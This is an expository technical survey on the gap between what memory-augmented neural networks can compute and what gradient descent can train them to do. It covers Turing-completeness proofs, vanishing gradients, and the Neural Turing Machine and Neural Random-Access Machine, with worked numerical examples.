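# Expressiveness and Trainability in Neural Networks with External Memory and Learned Control Flow

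## What a network can compute and what it can be trained to compute

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training searches for weights that make the outputs match a set of examples, usually by gradient descent. This procedure computes how a small change in each weight would change the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Some networks are organized like a computer, with a trained controller that issues instructions and an external memory that the controller reads and writes step by step. The memory is separate from the controller's weights and internal state. Under learned control flow, the controller's outputs also determine which operation runs next, how often it repeats and when execution ends. Given enough memory and time, such a network can in principle carry out any algorithm, but gradient descent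 often fails to find the weights for tasks as simple as adding two numbers.

Expressiveness is the range of computations that a network can carry out with some setting of its weights. Trainability is how reliably a given training procedure finds weights that carry out the wanted computation. A researcher can prove that a network is able to carry out a computation by writing down suitable weights by hand, without training it. Trainability depends on the optimiser, the examples and the starting weights as well as on the network, so it can change while expressiveness stays the same. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) gave the gap between the two as their motive in *Neural Turing Machines*, which made networks with a trainable external memory widely known. They wrote that "what is possible in principle is not always what is simple in practice".

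### Parts and terms

The controller is often a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The simplest kind computes h(t) = tanh(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) + b), where x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the hidden state, and W, U and b hold the weights. The tanh function maps every value into the range from −1 to 1. The same weights apply at every step, so a network of fixed size can run on an input of any length. Two common variants, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), add gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add.

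An ordinary computer reads one memory cell at a time, and gradient descent cannot directly learn which cell to choose. A tiny change in a weight either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it abruptly, so the gradient gives no information about which cell would have been better. A soft operation replaces the choice with a weighted mixture of all the options. If two cells hold 3 and 7 and the controller gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a soft read returns 3.4, which changes smoothly with the weights. But neither cell contains 3.4, and the error carries over into later steps. Discretisation replaces each soft choice in a trained model with its most probable option, which here gives 3. Control flow can be made soft in the same way, by running every available operation and mixing the results.

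Input-output supervision gives a network only the problem and its final answer, while an execution trace also records the steps between them. A curriculum orders the training examples from easy to hard, for instance two-digit sums before twenty-digit ones. The random seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, including its starting weights. The success rate across seeds is the share of otherwise identical runs that solve the task. Length generalisation means answering correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training. Researchers rely heavily on this test because a network can fit a finite set of short examples by memorising them, whereas an algorithm for addition works at every length.

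### What the proofs of Turing-completeness assume

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite set of internal states, an unlimited tape of cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. Turing machines can compute anything that an ordinary program can. A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* that recurrent networks of fixed size are Turing-complete.

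Siegelmann and Sontag's construction has no external memory. It cuts the Turing machine's tape at the head, which leaves two stacks, piles of symbols of which only the top one is accessible. The value q of a single unit stores a whole stack as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. To push a 0, the network replaces q with q/4 + 1/4, and to push a 1, it replaces q with q/4 + 3/4. To pop, it multiplies q by 4 and subtracts the top digit. A stack with 1 on top of 0 therefore has the value 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16, and pushing a 0 turns this into 29/64. To read the top symbol, the network computes 4q − 2 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, which gives the symbol itself. For 29/64 the result is −3/16, clipped to 0, and for 13/16 it is 5/4, clipped to 1. The reading is always exact because stored stacks never contain the digits 0 and 2, which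 leaves a gap between values with a 0 on top (below 1/2) and values with a 1 on top (at least 3/4). Siegelmann and Sontag found that 1,058 units suffice for a universal machine, one that runs any program supplied to it as data.

Each push adds a base-4 digit to q, so an unlimited tape needs unlimited precision. According to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), the precision in use at any moment is finite, but no fixed number of digits is enough for every computation. The proof also lets the network run for as many steps as it needs, while recurrent networks ordinarily do a fixed amount of work per input symbol. According to Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, pushing roughly 15 zeros exhausts the precision of a standard 32-bit number. They also thought backpropagation was unlikely to find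 solutions that rely on such carefully arranged arithmetic.

Without the two assumptions, simple recurrent networks are much less powerful. According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), such networks with on-off units recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states and no other memory can recognise. This is because a network with finitely many units, each taking finitely many values, has only finitely many joint states.

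Between these extremes, the kind of unit matters. Weiss and colleagues showed that an LSTM can use part of its state as a counter, adding or subtracting 1 while its gates sit at 0 or 1, whereas a GRU cannot keep a stable count because its whole state is confined to the range from −1 to 1. They trained both to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM was right up to n = 256 and then began to accept strings with one b too many. The GRU began making the same mistake at n = 39, within its training range. On a random test set, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. The LSTM's gates had not quite reached their limits, so its counter might rise by 0.99 for each a and fall by only 0.98 for each b. Training had stopped slightly short of weights that would make the counter far more accurate.

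In 2021 Chung and Siegelmann showed in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* that a recurrent network can be Turing complete without unlimited precision. They note that an unlimited tape must be stored in the digits of a few units, in an unlimited number of units, or in a separate memory that grows. They built the growing memory from two stacks, one for the tape on each side of the head, and attached it to a network of 54 units. Each unit holds at most a fixed number of tape symbols. The network stores the symbols nearest the head, and the stacks store the rest in blocks. When the network runs out of symbols on one side, it pops a block from that side's stack, and when it runs out of room there, it pushes one. The network takes three steps to simulate one step of the Turing machine.

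This theorem is closer to real hardware than the 1992 result, but it doesn't cover training. Pushing and popping are discrete, so gradients cannot pass through them, and Chung and Siegelmann leave the choice of a training method to later work. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) extends Turing completeness to the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and to the Neural GPU, a recurrent network built from convolutions, but again with arbitrary precision. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) argue that the assumptions in earlier proofs for recurrent networks and Transformers rule out effective optimisation. They pair a finite-precision controller with an environment that grows as needed, and train the controller to predict an expert's next action, because answers alone are not enough to identify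 every algorithm. Because the controller is given the right action at every step of training, no gradient has to pass through the memory.

### Why long computations are hard to train

To train a recurrent network, software unrolls it into one copy per time step, all with the same weights, and applies the chain rule from the final error back to the first step. This procedure is called backpropagation through time. When unrolled, a computation of 100 steps becomes a network 100 layers deep. In a long sequence described in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the first input passes through more than 1,000 matrix products to reach the output, and computing the gradient takes another 1,000.

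Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, expressed the effect of an early state on a later one as a product of matrices, one for each step between them. Such a product tends to shrink or grow exponentially with the number of steps. If each of 100 steps scales the gradient by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it reaches the first step, which is the vanishing gradient problem. Over 1,000 steps, the same factor leaves about 10^−46, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If each of 100 steps scales the gradient by 1.1, it grows about 14,000-fold, which is the exploding gradient problem.

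The smallest example is a single unit that multiplies its value by a weight w at every step, so that x(t) = x(0)·w^t. The derivative of the final value with respect to w is t·x(0)·w^(t−1). With x(0) = 1 and t = 100, this is about 0.003 for w = 0.9 and about 1.25 million for w = 1.1, so no single learning rate suits both. In a full network, each step back in time scales the gradient by at most the largest factor by which the recurrent weights stretch any vector, multiplied by the steepest slope of the squashing function. That slope is 1 for tanh but only 1/4 for the logistic sigmoid. If the recurrent weights of a sigmoid network do not stretch any vector, the gradient therefore shrinks by at least a factor of four per step, or about a million over ten steps.

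Suppose that a network runs something like a program, and a wrong choice at step 1 spoils the answer at step 100. The weights are the same at every step, so their gradient is a sum of contributions from all the steps. When gradients vanish, the contribution from step 1 is negligible compared with those from the last few steps. When they explode, one update can move the weights far from a region that training took a long time to reach. Pascanu and colleagues plotted the error of a one-unit network after 50 steps and found steep walls in the error surface.

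Gradient clipping prevents explosions by shrinking any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold, but it cannot restore a gradient that has vanished. A penalty on large recurrent weights also prevents explosions, but it makes anything stored in the state fade exponentially, so the state cannot serve as long-term memory. The LSTM addresses vanishing gradients with a memory cell that computes c(t) = f·c(t−1) + i·(new content), where f and i are gates. When f is 1, the old content passes on unscaled. A cell of external memory has the same advantage as long as the controller doesn't write to it.

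*Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016) measured how much of the advantage of gated networks comes from easier training. To measure capacity, the study had networks memorise random labels and counted the bits stored. Every architecture stored roughly five bits per weight, and the plain recurrent network stored slightly more than the gated ones. To measure trainability, the study used harder tasks, such as counting parentheses in several parallel streams, and tried 1,000 random combinations of training settings. With one layer, training diverged in 21.5% of trials for the plain network and 12.0% for the LSTM. With eight layers, the figures were 18.7% and 4.0%. Storage capacity is narrower than expressiveness, since it does not measure which algorithms a network can run. Still, the network with the most capacity was among the hardest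 to train, and its one-layer version did solve the tasks after an extensive search for good settings, which shows that suitable weights existed.

### The trade-off and three kinds of failure

Kant (2018), in *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, a survey of networks that learn programs, found a recurring "balancing act between expressiveness and trainability". More complex models can do more in theory, Kant wrote, but they don't achieve this in practice unless their designers also take steps to keep training effective. Kant's main examples were the Neural Turing Machine and its successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, which Kant described as Turing-complete given enough memory and time, but much harder to train than simpler models. Chung and Siegelmann do not call either machine Turing-complete, because both have a fixed amount of memory. Kant added that many models need numerous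 random restarts before training finds suitable starting weights.

The survey's pattern, drawn from published models with different tasks and training methods, has exceptions. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols. On binary addition, where guessing scores 50%, an LSTM reached 55.5%, while a simple recurrent network with a soft memory tape reached 100%, so the extra memory made the task learnable. The same tape network reached only 58.5% on binary multiplication, but that task needs more steps than the network takes. Added power therefore does not always make a network harder to train, and a structure that matches the task can improve both power and trainability.

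"Training failed" can mean different things in this literature, and each calls for a different response. Sometimes the network never fits the training examples, and the error stays high or diverges, as in the trials of Collins and colleagues. The cause may be poor optimisation or a network that is not expressive enough for the task, and the error curve alone does not show which.

In other cases the network fits its training examples but fails on longer inputs. Delétang and colleagues saw this even in models with enough capacity to fit the training data perfectly, and more data did not help. Once the training error is near zero, gradient descent has almost nothing left to correct. When an architecture failed, they concluded only that their training protocol had found no working weights, not that none exist.

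Training may succeed for some seeds and fail for others. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small Transformers from hundreds of seeds on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. At many network sizes, runs with identical data and settings fell into two clusters, those that generalised and those that did not. Single-layer models fitted the training lengths perfectly but failed on longer sums at every width. From three layers on, some runs succeeded, and the share of successes rose gradually with size. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports similar variation across five seeds on arithmetic tasks and attributes all of it to the starting weights, since every run used the same dataset.

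Because results vary with the random seed, the choice of statistic matters. Delétang and colleagues reported the best of ten seeds in their main results. The best score helps show whether an architecture can learn a task at all, but it is a poor guide to how often it will. An average can also hide the difference between runs, since 50% accuracy may mean that half are perfect and half are useless. If one run in twenty succeeds, ten runs give about a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give more than 99%. Restarting also requires a way to identify the successful run. When every run fits the training examples, only tests on longer inputs can do this.

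## The Neural Turing Machine, 2014: a memory that gradient descent can use

The Neural Turing Machine consists of a controller and a memory table with N cells, each holding a vector of numbers. In the 2014 experiments, the table had 128 cells of 20 numbers each. Graves and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, made every operation on the table soft, so that backpropagation through time can trace the effect of a network weight through any number of reads and writes. The controller accesses the table through read heads and write heads, each a group of controller outputs that sets where and how one access takes place. A head's position is an address, a list of N weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. In a table of four cells, the address (0, 1, 0, 0) points only at the second cell, while (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0) points mostly at the second cell and slightly at the first and third.

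### One time step

At step t, the controller receives the current input and the vector it read from memory at step t−1. A recurrent controller also uses its own hidden state. For each head, the controller outputs a key k, a key strength β, a gate g, a list of shift weights s and a sharpening exponent γ. Four operations turn these into a new address.

Content lookup compares the key with every cell and gives most weight to the cells that resemble it:

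w_c(i) = exp(β·K(k, M(i))) / Σ_j exp(β·K(k, M(j)))

M(i) is the content of cell i, and K is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Since K never exceeds 1, a perfect match stands out only if β is large. If one of 128 cells matches the key perfectly and the other 127 have a similarity of 0, the matching cell gets 2% of the weight with β = 1, 54% with β = 5 and 99% with β = 10. The cosine also depends on the whole cell, so a key that specifies only a small part of a cell can produce a flat address. Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019) pointed this out for a successor of the machine in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness*.

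Interpolation mixes the result of the lookup with the head's previous address:

w_g = g·w_c + (1 − g)·w(t−1)

When g = 1, the head moves to the address the lookup returns. When g = 0, the lookup has no effect and the head stays where it was. The gate is a sigmoid output, so it approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them. If it stays at 0.01 for 20 steps, 82% of the original address remains, unless a later operation restores the rest.

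The shift moves the address along the table:

w_s(i) = Σ_j w_g(j)·s(i − j)

If the machine allows shifts of −1, 0 and 1, then s has three weights that add up to 1. Putting all the weight on +1 moves the whole address forward by one cell. Cell numbers wrap around, so the first cell follows the last. Graves and colleagues usually produced s with a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. They also tried setting s from a single number. For example, 6.7 puts a weight of 0.3 on a shift of 6 and 0.7 on a shift of 7.

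Sharpening raises every weight to the power γ, which is at least 1, and rescales the results so that they again add up to 1:

w(i) = w_s(i)^γ / Σ_j w_s(j)^γ

A write head also outputs an erase vector e, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. The write, modelled on the gates of an LSTM, first multiplies each cell by 1 − w(i)·e, entry by entry, and then adds w(i)·a. It fully erases an entry only if both the cell's address weight and the corresponding entry of e are 1. Both vectors have a separate value for each entry, so a head can change only part of a cell. A read head returns the weighted sum r = Σ_i w(i)·M(i). *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (Faria and Candido Junior, 2026) describes a version in which the write comes first and the read uses the updated table. The controller's state and r together determine the output.

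With cells of 20 numbers and three possible shifts, a read head needs 26 control values per step and a write head needs 66. Copying a sequence of 20 vectors takes about 41 steps, so the controller must produce about 3,800 control values that work together. While the sequence arrives, the write head must keep g near 0, put almost all of s on the shift +1, erase the old content and add a usable encoding of the input. When the end marker arrives, the read head must switch to a large g and β and a key that matches the first cell of the sequence. It must then return to a small g and step forward at the same pace as the write head.

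The derivative of the read vector r with respect to the weight w(i) is the content of cell i. The gradient therefore shows how the output would change if the head gave more weight to any cell, which is the advantage over a discrete choice. But the weights always add up to 1, so if every cell holds the same vector, moving the head does not change r and the gradient for its position is zero. The read head can learn where to read only after the write head has put different vectors in different cells, and the write head gets a useful gradient only if a later read picks up what it wrote.

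### Blurring, sharpening and damage to the memory

Graves and colleagues illustrated blurring with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for shifts of −1, 0 and +1, which nearly hold the head still. If the address starts perfectly sharp, the central cell has 0.80 of the weight after one step. After two steps it has 0.8² + 2·0.1² = 0.66, including the 0.02 that moved away and came back. After ten steps, the centre has about 0.29 and each of its neighbours about 0.22. After 120 steps, about as many as a head needs to write the longest sequence in the 2014 copying test, the address would have a standard deviation of about five cells.

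Sharpening with an exponent of γ = 2 after the first step turns the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 into 0.01, 0.64 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.66, gives the centre a weight of 0.97. If the head sharpens at every step, the central weight settles at about 0.96 and stays there. Correcting the blur later is much harder. After ten steps without sharpening, an exponent of 2 raises the central weight only from 0.29 to 0.42, and reaching 0.96 takes an exponent of about 13.

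Large exponents cause a numerical problem because 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything much below 10^−45 to zero. When an address is spread evenly over 128 cells, each weight is 1/128, or 2^−7. Raising it to the power 22 gives 2^−154, about 4·10^−47, which becomes zero. The sum in the denominator is then also zero, and 0/0 produces NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through the gradient to the network's parameters and ends the training run. Content lookup produces an even spread whenever the key is equally similar to every cell, so the case is realistic. Faria and Candido Junior avoid the problem by computing the same formula with logarithms.

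Sharpening also increases the largest weight, even when it is on the wrong cell. If an incomplete shift leaves 0.45 on the correct cell and 0.55 on its neighbour, an exponent of γ = 10 turns these into 0.12 and 0.88. With the same exponent and an address split between two cells, the derivative of the sharpened weight with respect to the original one is 10 at an even split, but only about 3·10^−8 when one cell already has 0.9. A strongly sharpened address therefore behaves almost like the discrete choice that the soft operation replaced, switching abruptly near a tie and providing almost no gradient elsewhere. The controller needs blurred addresses to learn where a head should go, but it also needs sharp ones to keep its data intact.

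Blurring harms writes more than reads, because a blurred write permanently changes the table, while a blurred read affects only the vector it returns. A write replaces part of the content of every cell with a weight above zero, and content lookup gives every cell such a weight. Suppose a head writes a sequence into neighbouring cells, with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 around the intended cell and an erase vector of ones. Each cell first receives a little of the previous vector, then 80% of its own, and then loses a tenth of its content to the next write. It ends up with 72% of its own vector, 10% of the next one, 2% of the previous one and 16% of what it held before the sequence began. If an equally blurred head reads the cell back, the right content makes up 59% of the result.

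A cell that keeps 59% of its content can still store a zero or a one. If the earlier contents of the table also lay between 0 and 1, a one is read as at least 0.59 and a zero as at most 0.41, so a threshold can separate them. All the 2014 tasks had binary targets, which allowed some blur that real-valued targets would not. This tolerance runs out as leaks accumulate. A cell that receives an unwanted weight of 0.1 in each of 20 writes keeps only 12% of its content. The gradient through that cell shrinks by the same factor, so the external memory protects against vanishing gradients only as long as the writes stay sharp.

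### Content and location

A head can address memory in three ways. It can select a cell by its content. It can also shift from that cell to a neighbour, which lets it find a block of data and then pick an item within it. With the gate closed, it can instead move a fixed distance from its last position at each step, which lets it run through the table in order.

Graves and colleagues justified location addressing with an example from arithmetic. A procedure for multiplying x by y has to work whatever the two values are, so the controller needs to find x at a fixed location instead of searching for its value. But they noted that content addressing is "strictly more general" than location addressing, because a cell can contain its own location as part of its content. A machine with content lookup alone could number its cells and look up number 6 after number 5, so adding shifts does not make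 it more expressive.

In their experiments, though, a built-in shift that is redundant in theory "proved essential for some forms of generalisation". This is probably because a controller without it would have to learn to compute the next cell's number, and would see only the numbers that occur in training. A shift of +1 is the same operation at cell 5 and at cell 90, so training on sequences of 20 vectors is enough for the controller to learn to step through 100.

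Shifts also require the machine to store sequences in adjacent cells. The same lead authors described its drawbacks in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the Differentiable Neural Computer. They wrote that the Neural Turing Machine has no way to keep blocks of data from overlapping or to mark used cells as free again. When a write head jumps to another part of the table, the machine also loses the order of what it wrote before and after the jump.

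### The 2014 experiments

Graves and colleagues compared three networks on five tasks: a Neural Turing Machine with a feedforward controller, one with an LSTM controller, and a three-layer LSTM with no external memory. The feedforward controller has no hidden state of its own. They trained all three networks on input-output examples alone, so nothing in the training data showed what to store or where. They wanted to find out whether the machine would learn compact programs, and their main test was length generalisation.

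The type of controller affects how many heads the machine needs. Graves and colleagues compared the hidden state of an LSTM controller to the registers of a processor, which hold intermediate results. A feedforward controller can keep such results only in the table. With one read head, it can transform only one stored vector per step, so it needs two read heads to combine two vectors. However, its memory accesses are usually easier to interpret.

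| Task | Training examples | Feedforward controller: weights (heads) | LSTM controller: weights (heads) | LSTM alone: weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1–20 vectors | 17,162 (1) | 67,561 (1) | 1,352,969 |
| Repeat copy | 1–10 vectors, 1–10 repeats | 16,712 (1) | 66,111 (1) | 5,312,007 |
| Associative recall | 2–6 items | 146,845 (4) | 70,330 (1) | 1,344,518 |
| N-grams | 200 bits | 14,656 (1) | 61,749 (1) | 331,905 |
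| Priority sort | 20 vectors in, 16 out | 508,305 (8) | 269,038 (5) | 384,424 |

In the copy task, the network receives a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and an end marker, and must reproduce the sequence without further input. Both versions of the machine learned this much faster than the LSTM and reached a lower error. The networks were trained on sequences of up to 20 vectors, and the researchers then tested them on sequences of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 120. The LSTM copied sequences of up to 20 almost perfectly but failed on longer ones, and the part it copied correctly shrank as the sequence grew. The Neural Turing Machine made very few mistakes up to 50. At 120 it made a few more, and at one point it output a vector twice, so everything after it came one place late. A read head that failed to advance at a single step would cause this error. The size of the table limited how long a sequence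 the machine could copy, since after 128 cells the head wrapped around and overwrote the beginning.

Recordings of the memory showed that the network focused sharply on one cell at a time, moving forward through the cells to write and then through the same cells to read. Graves and colleagues summarised this behaviour as a short program with two loops, close to what a human programmer would write. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, retrained the original design and found errors in only 36 of 10,000 test sequences of length 120, each with a single wrong bit, so the duplicated vector was not a limit of the architecture.

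Repeat copy adds a number that tells the network how many times to output the sequence before it emits an end marker. All the networks solved the task within the training range, but the Neural Turing Machine did so much sooner. The LSTM did better here than on plain copying, which Graves and colleagues attributed to the shorter sequences and its larger size. The tests doubled either the sequence length to 20 vectors or the number of repeats to 20. The LSTM failed both tests, while the Neural Turing Machine copied the longer sequences almost perfectly. It also kept repeating past ten, but it lost count and emitted the end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. The loop it had learned therefore worked outside the training range, except for the stopping condition. The network received the number of repeats as a single scaled value, and Graves and colleagues thought that such a value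 does not carry over well to numbers outside the training range.

For associative recall, the network receives a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors, then one of the items again, and has to output the item that followed it. The Neural Turing Machine came close to zero error within about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not reached zero error after a million. The version with a feedforward controller learned faster than the one with an LSTM controller. It was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice the longest length used in training, and its average error was still below one bit per sequence on lists of 15. The recordings show that the controller wrote a compressed summary of each item into one cell at the end of that item. When the query arrived, the controller computed the same summary, found the matching cell by content and shifted by one to reach the next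 item.

The n-gram task tests whether a network can gather statistics during a sequence. Each sequence consists of 200 random bits in which the probability of a one depends on the previous five bits, called the context. The researchers drew a new probability for each of the 32 possible contexts in every sequence. If a context has occurred N1 times before a one and N0 times before a zero, the best possible prediction for the probability of a one is (N1 + ½)/(N1 + N0 + 1), so three ones and one zero give 0.7. The Neural Turing Machine predicted slightly better than the LSTM but never quite reached the optimum. It appeared to keep a cell for each context and to update it like a counter. One of its clear mistakes came from reading the cell for 01111 when the context was 01101.

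In priority sort, each of 20 vectors has a priority between −1 and 1, and the network has to output the 16 vectors with the highest priorities in order. Both versions of the machine did substantially better than the LSTM. The researchers had chosen 16 to see whether the network would build a binary heap, a tree that programmers use for sorting. Instead, it used a simpler method, storing each vector in a cell whose position depended roughly linearly on the priority. The read head then moved through the table from one end to the other. The feedforward controller needed eight heads for its best result. Graves and colleagues did not report tests on longer inputs for the n-gram and sorting tasks, so the evidence for length generalisation comes from copy, repeat copy and associative recall.

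They trained all networks with RMSProp, a variant of gradient descent, in the form that Graves had described in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013). For each weight, the method keeps running averages n and m of the squared gradient and the gradient, and retains 95% of the old average at each update. With ε for the current gradient and η for the learning rate, the change in the weight is

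Δ_new = 0.9·Δ_old − η·ε / √(n − m² + 0.0001)

The 0.9 is the momentum, which carries part of the last change into the next. The division makes the step sizes more similar for weights with large and small gradients, although the constant 0.0001 limits this effect for very small gradients. The division cannot restore the influence of an early time step, because it comes after backpropagation has added up the contributions of all time steps. The learning rate was 10^−4 or 3·10^−5, depending on the task and the network. For copying, the Neural Turing Machine's rate was more than three times the LSTM's. The researchers also limited every component of the gradient to the range from −10 to 10.

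### Why the results do not fit a simple trade-off

More powerful networks are not always harder to train. The Neural Turing Machine has a memory table, five control signals per head and two ways of addressing, yet it learned copying and associative recall much more easily than an LSTM. On copying, the LSTM did worse even though it had 79 times as many weights as the feedforward version of the machine. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (Collier and Beel, 2018) later confirmed the difference with ten runs per network, in which the machine learned to copy four to five times faster than an LSTM.

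The LSTM learned slowly even though it had enough storage for the copying task. The longest training sequence contained 160 bits, and the LSTM had 768 memory cells, each holding a real number. It eventually learned to copy sequences of that length almost perfectly. It learned more slowly because an LSTM has to learn a separate way of storing and retrieving the vector at each position, while the Neural Turing Machine can use one rule, "write here and move on", at every position. The Neural Turing Machine's memory can also grow without new weights, whereas the number of weights in an LSTM rises with the square of its hidden units. The machine's structure suits tasks that involve storing and replaying lists, and Graves and colleagues chose four of their five tasks from that family. Its advantage was small on the n-gram task, where the network has to estimate probabilities.

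The comparison is imperfect because the learning rates differed between the networks. In priority sort, the feedforward version also had more weights than the LSTM, so its better result there is weaker evidence about the memory itself. More importantly for trainability, Graves and colleagues gave no number of training runs and no success rate across seeds, so their learning curves don't show how often training worked. Zhang, Yu and Zhou (2015), in *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines*, often observed good convergence with a small memory, "although not always". Collier and Beel found seven open-source implementations, three of which had reports of gradients becoming NaN during training. The 2014 paper came without code and left several choices unspecified, including each head's starting address. Even in Faria and Candido Junior's numerically stable version, only 35% of runs were perfect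 on inputs longer than those in training.

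## The Neural Random-Access Machine, 2015: pointers, built-in operations and learned stopping

Many ordinary algorithms rely on pointers, which are stored numbers that give the address of another memory cell. In a linked list, each item holds a value and a pointer to the next item, so a program can reach the tenth item only by following the pointers from the first. The Neural Turing Machine stores vectors in its cells and moves its heads by content lookup and short shifts. To follow a pointer, it would have to turn the vector it had just read into a search key or a suitable series of shifts. In *Neural Random Access Machines*, Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever (2016) pointed out that this makes a number of natural algorithms cumbersome, even though they considered the Neural Turing Machine computationally universal. Their design, which first appeared in November 2015, has built-in operations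 for arithmetic, comparisons and dereferencing a pointer (fetching the content of the cell it points to), so the controller only has to learn how to combine them.

### Registers, modules and soft circuits

The machine works with the integers from 0 to M − 1. It has a few registers and a memory of M cells, and each register or cell holds one integer. So that gradients can pass through its operations, the machine stores each integer as a list of M probabilities, one for each possible value. With M = 5, a register that certainly holds 2 is stored as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and one that holds 2 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1 is stored as (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1, 0).

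Fourteen modules with no trainable weights operate on these distributions. Three return the constants 0, 1 and 2. INC and DEC add and subtract 1, ADD and SUB add and subtract two numbers, and MIN and MAX return the smaller and larger of two numbers. Three comparison modules test for "less than", "less than or equal" and "equal", returning 1 for true and 0 for false. READ and WRITE access the memory. Arithmetic is modulo M, so with M = 5 the sum of 3 and 4 is 2.

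A module m with arguments A and B returns the value c with probability

P(c) = Σ_a Σ_b P(A = a)·P(B = b)·[m(a, b) = c]

where the square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Adding two registers that each hold 2 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1 gives 4 with probability 0.81, 5 with probability 0.18 and 6 with probability 0.01. The formula treats the arguments as independent even when both come from the same register. Adding one of these registers to itself therefore also gives 5 with probability 0.18, although twice an integer is never odd, and a test of whether the register equals itself returns "true" with a probability of only 0.82. These errors disappear when every register holds a definite value.

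At each step the controller, a feedforward network or an LSTM, connects the modules into a circuit. The modules run in a fixed order, and each can take its arguments from the registers or from the outputs of earlier modules. The controller chooses softly, so each argument is a mixture of the distributions from all the sources. It then refills each register with a mixture of the old register values and the module outputs. With four registers, the controller produces about 300 numbers per step, compared with 92 for a Neural Turing Machine with one read head and one write head. If all the choices were discrete, there would be about 2·10^25 possible circuits, although many would do the same thing.

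READ is the first module in the sequence and WRITE is the last, so a circuit can fetch a number, change it and store the result in a single step. But a circuit that computes an address has to wait until the next step to read from it. In some settings, Kurach and colleagues ran the whole sequence two or more times per step, which removes this limit but makes the circuit deeper.

From each register, the controller receives only the probability that the value is 0. The number of weights therefore does not depend on M, and a trained controller can run with a larger memory. The restriction also forces the controller to use the modules instead of computing the answer itself. It can still react to comparisons, since their results are always 0 or 1. Once the controller's choices are made discrete, a feedforward controller with four registers can produce at most 16 circuits, one for each combination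 of zero and non-zero registers, so a person can check the learned program by hand.

### Memory access through pointers

The memory is a table of M × M probabilities, with one row for each cell and one column for each value a cell might hold. A pointer is also a list of M probabilities, so the machine can use any number it has read or computed as an address. READ with a pointer p returns the mixture Σ_i p(i)·M(i), where M(i) is row i of the table. For example, a soft read with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on cells containing 3 and 7 returns a distribution with probability 0.9 on 3 and 0.1 on 7. If the cells held plain numbers, the same read would return 3.4. If the machine uses the distribution as a pointer, it reads mostly from cell 3 and slightly from cell 7.

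WRITE stores a value a by replacing each row M(i) with (1 − p(i))·M(i) + p(i)·a, where p(i) is the pointer's weight on row i. A pointer spread over several rows therefore damages the memory much as a blurred write head does in the Neural Turing Machine. If the pointer has a weight of 0.8 on the intended row, a fifth of the old content stays there and some of the new value ends up in other rows.

Kurach and colleagues left out content lookup because comparing a key with every cell takes longer as the memory grows. Their machine is no faster during training, since a soft read mixes all M rows. After discretisation, however, a read accesses one cell directly and takes the same time regardless of memory size.

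### The stopping rule and the loss

The memory contains the problem at the start and should contain the answer at the end. At each step t, the controller also outputs a number f(t) between 0 and 1, its willingness to stop. The probability of stopping after step t is

p(t) = f(t)·(1 − f(1))·(1 − f(2))·…·(1 − f(t−1))

The machine has a maximum of T steps, and the last step receives whatever probability is left. The loss is

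L = −Σ_t p(t)·Σ_i log M_t(i, y(i))

where i runs over the cells that should contain the answer, y(i) is the correct value for cell i, and M_t(i, y(i)) is the probability that the cell holds this value after step t.

Suppose the only answer cell holds the correct value with probability 0.1 after step 1, 0.5 after step 2 and 0.9 after step 3. If f(1) = 0.1, f(2) = 0.5 and T = 3, the machine stops after steps 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and the loss is 0.59. A machine that always continued to step 3 would have a loss of 0.11, so gradient descent lowers f(1) and f(2). The machine can therefore learn when to stop without examples of correct stopping times. Kurach and colleagues knew of no earlier model with a differentiable stopping rule, and later networks, including some Transformers, use other versions of the idea.

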